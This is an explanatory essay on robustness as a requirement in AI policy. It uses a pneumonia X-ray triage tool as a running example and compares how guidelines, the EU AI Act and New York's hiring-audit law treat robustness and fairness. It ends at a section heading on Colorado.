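# Robustness in AI policy: why it gets less attention than fairness and trustworthiness, and how regulators could make it a workable requirement

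## What robustness means, and how it relates to fairness and trustworthiness

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep meeting a specified standard of behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a program derives a statistical model from example data. A model that does well on data resembling those examples can do much worse on other data, so lawmakers and standards bodies include robustness among the properties they want from AI. They usually list it alongside fairness, the absence of unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups. Both fall under trustworthiness, a broader policy term that also tends to cover transparency and safety. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, the categories subject to the Act's main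 product requirements. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the Article gives no metric or threshold for deciding what is appropriate.

Suppose a company sells a triage tool that flags chest X-rays from a hospital's emergency department that suggest pneumonia, so that a radiologist reads them first. The company developed the tool on images from three hospitals and now wants to sell it to fifty more, where it may be less accurate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a radiology review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on data from outside their development setting. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, gives an example of how this can happen, describing a pneumonia model that relied on incidental details such as hooks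 at the edges of the X-rays.

### Robustness of what, and to what

A model is often first defined as robust if small changes in input cause small changes in output. Tamponi and colleagues consider this too abstract to test because it doesn't specify which changes count, which outputs matter or how much they may vary. They divide the problem into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"), and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

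Which aspect of performance should stay stable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a children's video filter, Tamponi and colleagues would rather block some harmless videos than let harmful ones through, while the operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. With the X-ray tool, a patient whose pneumonia goes unflagged waits longer, and a false flag takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. The natural measure to protect is therefore sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that the tool flags. False flags also need a cap, because a tool that flagged every image would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

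Freiesleben and Grote turn the two questions into a definition with four parts. The *target* is whatever must stay stable. The *modifier* is whatever changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is the largest acceptable movement in the target. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

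Here d measures distance, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, as an experimenter would, instead of just observing it. For the X-ray tool, T could be sensitivity and M the scanner.

The words "for every" make this definition demanding. If sensitivity falls too far on even one scanner in the domain, the claim of robustness is false, however rare that scanner is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by their likelihood and so can give a reassuring estimate when the worst case is disastrous but improbable. The choice of domain therefore matters a great deal, and nobody can sensibly claim robustness to everything, since any model's performance drops under some conditions. The tolerance also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set it much tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that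 detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

A vague claim about the X-ray tool might read: "The tool is robust across clinical settings." It would be hard to say what result could refute it. A precise claim might read:

> The tool flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases at every hospital, compared with 93% at the hospitals where the company developed it. It flags no more than 15% of patients without pneumonia. These figures apply to adults X-rayed in an emergency department on any of five named scanner models.

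*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement of this kind a robustness claim, meaning an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions. The 90% and 15% figures are its acceptance criteria, the thresholds that determine whether a measured result supports the claim. The claim does not cover children, a sixth scanner or deliberately altered images, so a hospital that cares about those needs further claims with their own evidence.

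The 90% floor also rules out tools that perform consistently badly, which a tolerance of three percentage points alone would not. Freiesleben and Grote measure robustness against the model's own starting performance, so a tool that caught only half of pneumonia cases at every hospital would count as stable. They therefore treat good performance under the original conditions as a precondition for discussing robustness usefully. A regulator would want the robustness claim itself to include this precondition, as Owotogbe and colleagues' definition does with the phrase "specified acceptable behaviour".

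### Distribution shift

Many of the changes that matter are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift has three main types.

The inputs can change. A hospital replaces its scanner, and the same lungs now produce images with a different contrast and resolution.

The frequency of outcomes can change. Suppose the tool flags 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia, it produces 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so about 69% of its flags are right. At a hospital where only 50 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it produces 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 32% are right. The tool's sensitivity is still 90%, but radiologists there may soon stop taking its flags seriously.

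The relation between input and outcome can also change, so that the correct answer for the same image is different. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres with different labelling policies, where a faint shadow that one hospital records as pneumonia may count as normal at another. Medical advances can also change the relation. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that a model trained on patients from before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19 would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had the vaccine.

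Different types of shift call for different remedies. According to Castro and colleagues, developers can correct for a change in how common a disease is if they know the new frequency, and can reduce scanner differences by bringing images to a common resolution and brightness. They see no clear solution to a change in labelling short of laborious relabelling. Shifts can also occur together. In one of their examples, a team trains a prostate cancer model on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then deploys it on ordinary clinical scanners with older patients. Image quality and age have both changed, and the model may have learned a false link between image quality and cancer risk.

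A shift in conditions need not do any harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered two published classifiers' internal numerical representations of chest X-rays in a way that guaranteed the outputs would not change. A statistical monitor applied to the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor applied to the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, with blur, noise and similar changes, the alarm rates were 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor. Both classifiers had missed the study's quality threshold on these images, so the figures are little guide to clinical performance, but the first result still shows that a monitor can detect a change that does not affect the outputs. Showing that a system lacks robustness therefore requires measuring the target, not just detecting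 that conditions have changed.

### Natural changes, attacks and neighbouring terms

Natural robustness is robustness to changes nobody intended, such as a new scanner or an older population. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has deliberately made to cause errors. Freiesleben and Grote mention noise, invisible to people, that leads a model to classify a harmless mole as malignant with high confidence.

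Deliberate attacks and unintended changes in data call for different tests, even in similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that used the same general kind of neural network and measured how well it separated diseased from healthy cases before and after a change. One study subjected a kidney cancer detector to six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Neither result could substitute for the other; Owotogbe and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. The legal meaning of robustness may be narrower, since Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as assigning unintentional causes to robustness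 and deliberate ones to cybersecurity.

Robustness is closely related to accuracy, reliability and security, but distinct from them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values and reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. *Robustness*, a handbook entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, similarly treats failure in normal operation as a matter of reliability, and unauthorised access that compromises privacy as a matter of security. So if the X-ray tool misses many pneumonias on ordinary images, it is inaccurate. If it crashes every few days on those images, it is unreliable. If an intruder copies patient files, its security has been breached, even if every flag remains correct. The tool lacks robustness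 only if its performance breaks down under changed conditions.

NIST warns that accuracy and robustness may conflict. One reason, according to Freiesleben and Grote, is that some defences against attack limit the features a model can use for prediction, which may make it less accurate on ordinary data.

### How policy ranks the terms

Policy documents agree that robustness and fairness are both part of trustworthiness, but they arrange them differently. The EU's guidelines, whose seven requirements *Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces, put "technical robustness and safety" on the same level as "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also lists seven characteristics. Fairness is one of them, while robustness is included under "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the others. NIST therefore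 gives robustness a less visible but more fundamental place than the EU does. This arrangement may change, because NIST is revising the framework and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

Fairness is a goal that concerns the outcomes people receive and whether differences between those outcomes are justified. Robustness is a property of a system's behaviour, and people value it mostly as a means to other goals. Suppose the company finds that its tool is equally sensitive for heavier and lighter patients at the three original hospitals. If a new scanner degrades images of heavier patients more than others, that equality disappears even though nobody has changed the tool. Freiesleben and Grote describe the same pattern in lending, where a model at first treated demographic groups fairly but within months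 gave marginalised groups higher interest rates, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. Under their definition of robustness, a fairness measure can itself be the target that must stay stable.

A system can be robust without being fair. A tool that missed twice as many cases among women as among men at every hospital would be stable but unfair. Owotogbe and colleagues also list fairness among the properties that may suffer when developers make a system more robust. One way to address both robustness and fairness is to set a pass mark for worst-group performance, meaning performance in the declared group or condition where the system does worst. Otherwise, an overall sensitivity of 90% could hide a sensitivity of 72% in a tenth of patients and 92% in the rest.

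Trustworthiness seems to require robustness too, but it is hard to say how much. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a limit on this requirement. In a simple version of his argument, a trustworthy verdict must be robust, meaning that it stays the same for every image within some fixed small distance. Suppose that a chain of realistic images connects an X-ray that the tool flags to one that it does not, with each image closer to the next than that distance. If the flag on the first image is trustworthy, the tool must also flag the next image, and so on along the chain, including the last image, which by assumption it does not flag. Under these assumptions, only a tool that flags everything or nothing avoids the contradiction. Hornischer's main theorem replaces the assumption about chains with further principles about trustworthiness. He considers a probabilistic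 notion of robustness a promising start towards a solution. The result counts against regulators demanding a fixed safety margin around every input. The precise claim above uses a 90% rate instead, which leaves room for borderline images.

### From a property to a rule

Four instruments could give such a claim practical force. A standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out agreed technical specifications or test methods. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and following it creates a legal presumption of compliance. An audit is a structured assessment of whether the available evidence meets stated criteria. A conformity assessment is a check before sale, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements. A deployment condition is a limit or duty attached to permission to use a system, such as a duty to remeasure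 the X-ray tool's sensitivity whenever a hospital changes its scanner. Such limits can restrict a system to its operating domain, meaning the declared conditions in which it is designed and permitted to work.

The policy argument for robustness makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that robustness is under-recognised. Nolte and colleagues see little scholarly work on it compared with explainability and fairness, though a guideline can also neglect robustness by naming it prominently without specifying it. The second is that other goals depend on robustness. This claim is partly conceptual, as the lending case suggests, and partly empirical, because it matters how often and how badly fairness or safety results fail to carry over to new conditions. The third, a practical claim, is that robustness can be made enforceable. This requires someone with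 authority to set the target, the changes it must withstand, the domain and the tolerance for a particular use, and to refuse or restrict a system that fails to meet these requirements.

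## Counts of guidelines and research: does robustness get less attention?

Several research groups have counted the principles that appear in AI guidelines. Their figures offer a first test of whether robustness is under-recognised, but the answer depends on what counts as attention. A document *names* robustness if it mentions it as a property that AI systems should have, and *defines* it if it states which behaviour must stay stable, under which changes and within what limits. An authority *enforces* robustness if it can refuse, restrict or penalise a system that lacks it. Most of the counts measure only naming. A hospital's code of ethics could name robustness by calling for "robust and fair" tools, without giving the maker of an X-ray triage tool any figure to meet.

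### What reviewers of guidelines found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, mostly from companies, governments and research institutions. They labelled the contents with codes and grouped the codes into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Robustness is not among the principles or the codes. The nearest principle is non-maleficence, the duty to avoid causing harm, which includes safety and security and appears in 60 documents.

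Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, examined a smaller set of 22 prominent guidelines more strictly, counting an issue only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. Fairness met this standard in 18 guidelines and "safety, cybersecurity" in 16. A gap of two means little in such a small sample, especially since six of the 22 came from two organisations. Four were annual reports by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social implications, and two were successive versions of one document from the engineering association IEEE.

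The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers divided up the initial reading, and one person then went through all the documents to make the coding consistent. The review combines reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in one category, which it found in 78% of documents. Fairness was also among the five most common principles. The review summarises a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues, who found fairness in all 36 of their documents and safety and security in 81%.

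| Review | Documents | Fairness | Category nearest to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 68 (81%) | Non-maleficence: 60 (71%) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | Safety and security: 81% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 18 (82%) | Safety, cybersecurity: 16 (73%) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Among the top five | Reliability, safety, security, trustworthiness: 78% |

In the first three reviews, fairness leads the nearest category by 9 to 19 percentage points. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, which compares several such reviews, identifies justice and fairness as the only principle that all of them treat as core. However, a study for the Council of Europe (2020) found no principle common to all 116 documents it examined.

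The ranking also depends on who wrote the documents. In the sample of 200, companies most often advocated the category that includes reliability (87.5% of their documents), while non-governmental organisations most often advocated fairness (88.2%) and governments transparency (89.5%). A review with more company documents would therefore tend to rank reliability and safety higher.

### How the categories affect the count

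The larger problem is that none of these four reviews counted robustness separately. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows why a reviewer might not. Under the principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lives, and the accompanying explanation describes the three issues as interlinked. The EU's guidelines also pair robustness with safety. Both documents are in Hagendorff's sample and have robustness in a heading, but his table has no row for it, so the natural place to count them is under safety.

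The figure of 60 for non-maleficence is therefore a poor measure of how many guidelines mention robustness. Some of the 60 may concern only bodily harm or cyberwarfare. Others may be about fairness, since Jobin and colleagues report that guidelines interpret harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Some references to dependable performance also fall outside the category. For example, a few guidelines recommend reliability as a way to build trust, and Jobin and colleagues discuss these under the separate principle of trust.

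The fairness category in the same review is also broad. It includes accessibility, redress and the distribution of AI's benefits, along with bias and discrimination. A document could count towards the 68 because it calls for people to be able to appeal against automated decisions, even if it doesn't mention unjustified differences in outcomes between groups. The comparison is therefore between two broad groups of concerns, rather than between fairness and robustness alone.

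Newer reviews have kept similar categories. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, finds that transparency and privacy are the most frequently cited principles, followed by fairness and several others, with safety last in the list. Robustness is not in the list, but a review of reviews can hardly count it separately when the original reviews did not. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the EU, the US, China and the IEEE using a standard form. The form has a row for fairness and non-discrimination and another for safety and security, so a passage on robustness would have to go under safety or "other". More usefully, the form also records whether a document defines its principles clearly and gives concrete ways to implement them.

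### Counts that include robustness by name

When researchers give robustness a named category, most of the gap disappears. A team at MIT maintains a classification of AI risks that includes the category "lack of capability or robustness". In 2024 the team checked which risks appeared in published frameworks that try to list or classify the dangers of AI. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that 63% of the frameworks covered unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and 59% covered lack of capability or robustness.

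The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since applied its classification to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains the archive. A language model scores how fully each document covers each risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, the scores run from 1 to 3, and good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. This is a stricter test than checking whether a risk is mentioned in a list of values.

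CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists the three most-covered risks in a pilot with more than 950 documents as governance failure, security vulnerabilities and attacks, and lack of transparency or interpretability. Robustness was not among them. In newer results, which use a snapshot from 23 March 2026, the top five risks include lack of capability or robustness but not discrimination. Security vulnerabilities and attacks are also in the top five, and that category probably includes some material on adversarial robustness. On this evidence, governance documents in the archive discuss robustness at least as widely as they discuss discrimination.

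Several limitations weaken this reversal as evidence. The archive consists mostly of US government proposals in English, the majority of them federal, so it cannot represent policy worldwide. It also usually leaves out general laws that affect AI without being about it, such as anti-discrimination law. That omission makes fairness look less prominent in law than it is, although omitting general product-safety law may do the same to robustness. The category is also wider than robustness. A bill about chatbots giving wrong answers could count as covering "lack of capability" even if it doesn't address changed conditions. The pilot also compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before using one of the models to classify the rest of about a thousand.

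Recent US policy also suggests that governments don't always put fairness first. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, has a section on investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". It recommends that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme that includes work on adversarial robustness. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other settings where lives are at stake. In the same plan, the White House instructs NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

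The contrast has limits, because diversity, equity and inclusion are not the same as fairness, and NIST's framework deals with harmful bias under its own heading. The plan also treats robustness mainly as a research problem and does not say how robust a system must be before a company may sell it or an agency may use it. A maker of X-ray software could benefit from the research the plan calls for, but would have no new requirement to meet.

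### Research on robustness

Technical researchers seem unlikely to have neglected robustness, even if policymakers have. Nolte and colleagues draw on an extensive machine-learning literature covering images, language, noisy data and deliberate attacks. The work they cite on adversarial robustness goes back to 2013. Researchers have also studied less obvious changes, such as feedback loops. For instance, a film recommender's suggestions can gradually alter what its users like, so that their preferences no longer match the system's original data.

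Whether researchers publish more on robustness or on fairness is harder to say, because papers are also difficult to categorize. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that about 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, were related to safety, and they give AI safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability as examples. A paper on whether an image classifier works in fog might belong in that group or in ordinary computer vision, and such choices could change the total considerably.

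Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property, such as fairness or robustness, alongside a system's performance on its main task. The number of papers doesn't indicate the size of the field, because the reviewers selected highly cited papers and balanced them across language, vision and other applications. The papers contain a good deal of technical work but little advice on how to use it. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve the additional measure as well as report it, but only 48 examined how that affected other measures. In 59, they made no recommendation about how developers should use the results.

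Legal research gives more support to the premise that robustness gets less attention. The studies of explainability and fairness in the AI Act that Nolte and colleagues cite date from 2022 to 2024, while their full analysis of robustness appeared in 2025. They say that scholars had neglected both robustness and cybersecurity, which is an expert judgement rather than a count of the literature. The lag is short, and Tamponi and colleagues' work on Article 15, also from 2025, has reduced it.

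Despite the lag, European policy researchers had recognised the importance of robustness more than four years before the Act's adoption. *From technical to policy solutions* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin, 2020), written for the European Commission's own research centre, called robustness and explainability key elements for future regulation of AI. It proposed that regulators establish methods for assessing robustness that suit the context in which a system is used. A simple lack of awareness is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of a threshold in the final law.

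### Named, defined or enforced

The claim that robustness gets less attention than fairness is weakest when attention means being named in policy documents. In the older reviews, fairness appears more often than the categories that may include robustness. In the MIT classification, however, the two get similar coverage in risk frameworks, and robustness gets more in a largely American archive. None of these results shows that policy documents generally omit robustness, and the OECD and EU guidelines name it in their headings.

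The premise that robustness gets less attention than fairness holds better for how clearly guidelines define the two terms, but fairness's advantage is easy to exaggerate because many guidelines leave it vague too. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality in machine learning, explains at length what discrimination means under international law, but that most other documents only mention the concept. Among guidelines that do explain fairness, one connects it with socio-economic opportunities for all and another with the absence of unjust harm, so a developer could satisfy the second and still fail the first. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 22 guidelines he reviewed, although almost all 22 suggested that technical solutions existed.

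Robustness is in a similar position in guidelines and a somewhat worse one in law. The OECD describes it as "the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions", which gives a general idea of the changes involved but no tolerance. The AI Act does not define robustness, whereas an earlier EU law already defined cybersecurity. The missing definition matters because, as Roth and colleagues argue, the Act relies on an implicit assumption that every requirement has at least one metric that can measure it accurately. They regard both robustness and fairness as abstract goals that nobody can observe directly, so someone has to choose a stand-in, such as accuracy on a particular set of images. A developer could test the X-ray tool on blurred copies of existing images or on new images from another hospital, and the tool might pass one test and fail the other.

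Enforcement is rare for every principle in these guidelines. Of the 200 documents in the largest review, 98% contained non-binding guidance and only 4.5% proposed binding rules, with a few doing both. Most date from 2017 to 2019, so the figures describe policy before the AI Act. A more recent analysis, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, suggests that enforcement is still rare. It scores 21 instruments on 29 types of risk, giving 0 if an instrument does not address a risk, 1 if it refers to it, 2 if it includes some provisions to reduce it and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a bare reference. The scale does separate mention from enforcement, but the scores are one person's judgements, and an average across so many risks will be low if most instruments deal with only a few of them.

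Fairness has an advantage here because some jurisdictions require bias audits for certain systems. Robustness also has legal force, through Article 15 of the AI Act, but there is no pass mark. An authority would have to decide how much loss of sensitivity on a new scanner was too much before it could act against the X-ray tool.

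## Why fairness was turned into rules first

New York City passed a law on bias in automated hiring tools in late 2021, more than two years before the EU adopted its robustness requirement. This head start has five plausible explanations. Fairness rules could build on discrimination law, and fairness could be reported as a simple ratio. Victims of unfair treatment could be identified, and fairness had organised advocates. Policymakers folded robustness into broader terms such as "trustworthy" and "safe", and researchers on fairness and robustness may have worked separately. The record supports the first two explanations well. The other three are partly true as descriptions, but the claim that they held back rules on robustness is mostly conjecture.

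### Discrimination law and the four-fifths rule

Under US employment law, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The usual way to detect it is to compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and agencies have used for nearly 50 years, according to *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Constangy.

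New York's Local Law 144 applies the same arithmetic to software that selects or scores applicants. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the calculation is:

impact ratio = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

This is below 0.80, and six more women would have to advance for the tool to reach the guideline. Under federal practice, a ratio of 0.70 would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 is less strict than federal practice. It requires an employer to hire an independent auditor to calculate the ratios every year and to publish a summary. But it sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using a tool with a ratio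 of 0.70, or even 0.30, without violating it.

The city could therefore base much of its rule on earlier law, including the calculation and the groups to compare, since auditors use the sex and race categories that employers already report to the EEOC. Earlier law also gave the industry a familiar threshold of 0.80. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for this figure even though Local Law 144 doesn't require it, because a lower one can attract scrutiny.

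Robustness had no comparable head start in Europe, where Nolte and colleagues describe it as a new term in legislation. The legal tradition behind it is the EU's usual approach to product safety, which the AI Act follows. Lawmakers set broad "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical details afterwards. Any numbers therefore come last, whereas the number used in hiring was decades older than the AI law.

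A rule that builds on discrimination law is also vulnerable to changes in that law. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, for review. The National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared.

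Constangy expects liability for disparate impact to continue after the guidelines end. Local Law 144 requires its ratios regardless of federal practice, so employers in New York would still have to publish them. But a published ratio of 0.70 would matter less if federal agencies no longer treated 0.80 as a warning line.

### Why robustness has no equally simple number

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor only has to count how many people applied and how many advanced in each group, without establishing which applicants would have done the job well. A similar ratio for the X-ray tool might be its sensitivity on a new scanner divided by its sensitivity at the original hospitals. If these were 84% and 93%, the ratio would be 0.90, and a regulator could set a pass mark for it. However, calculating it would require a reliable diagnosis for each patient examined on the new scanner, to establish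 which of them had pneumonia.

It is also less clear what to compare for robustness than for fairness. Employment law lists a few groups to compare, but no law lists the changes that an X-ray tool must withstand. The tool might keep 90% of its original sensitivity on one scanner, 75% on another and 97% on slightly blurred images. A company free to choose among these tests could report only the 97%. A rule based on the share of sensitivity kept would also need a separate cap on false flags.

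But fairness is not a simpler idea than robustness. The impact ratio is easy to calculate partly because it leaves out so much, including whether the tool picks suitable applicants. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be useless for hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that relied on applicant scores from a random number generator. Other measures of fairness, such as equal sensitivity for men and women, require the same knowledge of true outcomes as the robustness figure. Fairness had the advantage that one of its easiest measures was already standard in employment practice.

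Auditors apply even this measure inconsistently. The ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the 116 audits in *Auditing the Audits* contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

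Missing data can change the ratio more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 60% of men and 48 of 100 women, for a ratio of exactly 0.80, and there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 48 out of 120, or 40%, and the ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the rate would rise to 68 out of 120, or about 57%, and the ratio to 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under worst-case assumptions of this kind, compared with 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic make-up as the others.

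### Victims, advocates, labels and research communities

Discrimination law names groups whose members can complain, which makes some victims of unfair software easy to identify. In the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, a system had automatically rejected all older applicants. A patient whose pneumonia goes unflagged after a hospital replaces its scanner is equally a victim, but the law has no category for people harmed by a change of scanner, and the mistake may look like an ordinary error. Fairness had an advantage more because the affected groups were identifiable than because individual victims were. Individual victims of unfair hiring tools are often hard to identify too, and Wright and colleagues point out that job seekers are unlikely to know whether a tool they encounter is subject to Local Law 144.

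There is good evidence that advocates took part in making the rules. Local Law 144 grew out of earlier efforts to make the city government's own algorithms more transparent, and civil rights advocates commented on the drafts alongside researchers, auditors and businesses. The American Civil Liberties Union later employed two of the six researchers who reviewed the audits conducted under the law. In Colorado, EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations pressed for stronger rules on automated decisions.

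Businesses also organised. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of a hiring tool and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. Advocates may have helped get the law passed, but that does not show that robustness lacked rules because it lacked advocates. A robustness proposal that failed because it had no organised support would be better evidence.

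There is also good evidence that robustness has been absorbed into broader goals. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as a means to the AI Act's aim of trustworthy AI. The EU's ethics guidelines, on which the Act draws, explain technical robustness largely by its role in preventing harm. But lists of principles for trustworthy AI usually include fairness too. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme Responsible Ai UK, names both among seven widely accepted principles and warns that the dimensions of trust are nebulous and difficult to measure. Inclusion in these lists therefore cannot explain why only fairness became a reporting rule. Fairness, unlike robustness, also existed in law independently of them.

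Treating robustness as part of "safe" may even have helped it in some industries. The white paper reports significant progress in assessing conventional machine-learning systems using an operational design domain, another name for the operating domain. An engineer who restricts a vehicle to conditions in which it performs well is dealing with robustness, even if the rules use a different word. Some of the apparent gap could therefore be a difference in vocabulary.

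The evidence is weakest for the idea that separate research communities caused the gap. Nolte and colleagues describe a divide between machine learning and law, not between fairness and robustness researchers. For example, technical researchers mostly study the robustness of models, while the AI Act regulates whole systems, of which a model is only one part. Nolte and colleagues presented their work on robustness at the 2025 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Gerchick and colleagues also presented their work on hiring audits. One conference proves little either way, and a study of who cites whom would be a better test.

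### What happened after New York required the ratio

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents as job applicants might, taking up to 30 minutes for each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool was in use. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire graduates of one university, so it may not represent the wider job market. Also, 124 of the employers had no New York vacancies at the time.

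These low numbers do not show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, for instance because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion, so two employers could use identical software and disagree about whether they needed an audit. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these is true. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

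Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published audits were below 0.8. In the larger set of audits up to November 2024, however, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%.

Employers may also withhold bad results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. According to Wright and colleagues, this could be rational because a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published figures as evidence could cost much more than the penalties, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

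Official enforcement did little to change these incentives. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

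A robustness rule could fail in the same ways. If the company selling the X-ray tool could decide whether the rule applied to it, choose the test images and withhold a bad result, even a precise measure of sensitivity would protect few patients. New York's experience therefore weakens the argument that robustness mainly needs a number, because a number helps only if an authority can establish who must report it, check how they obtained it and act on a bad one.

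### Colorado's repeal

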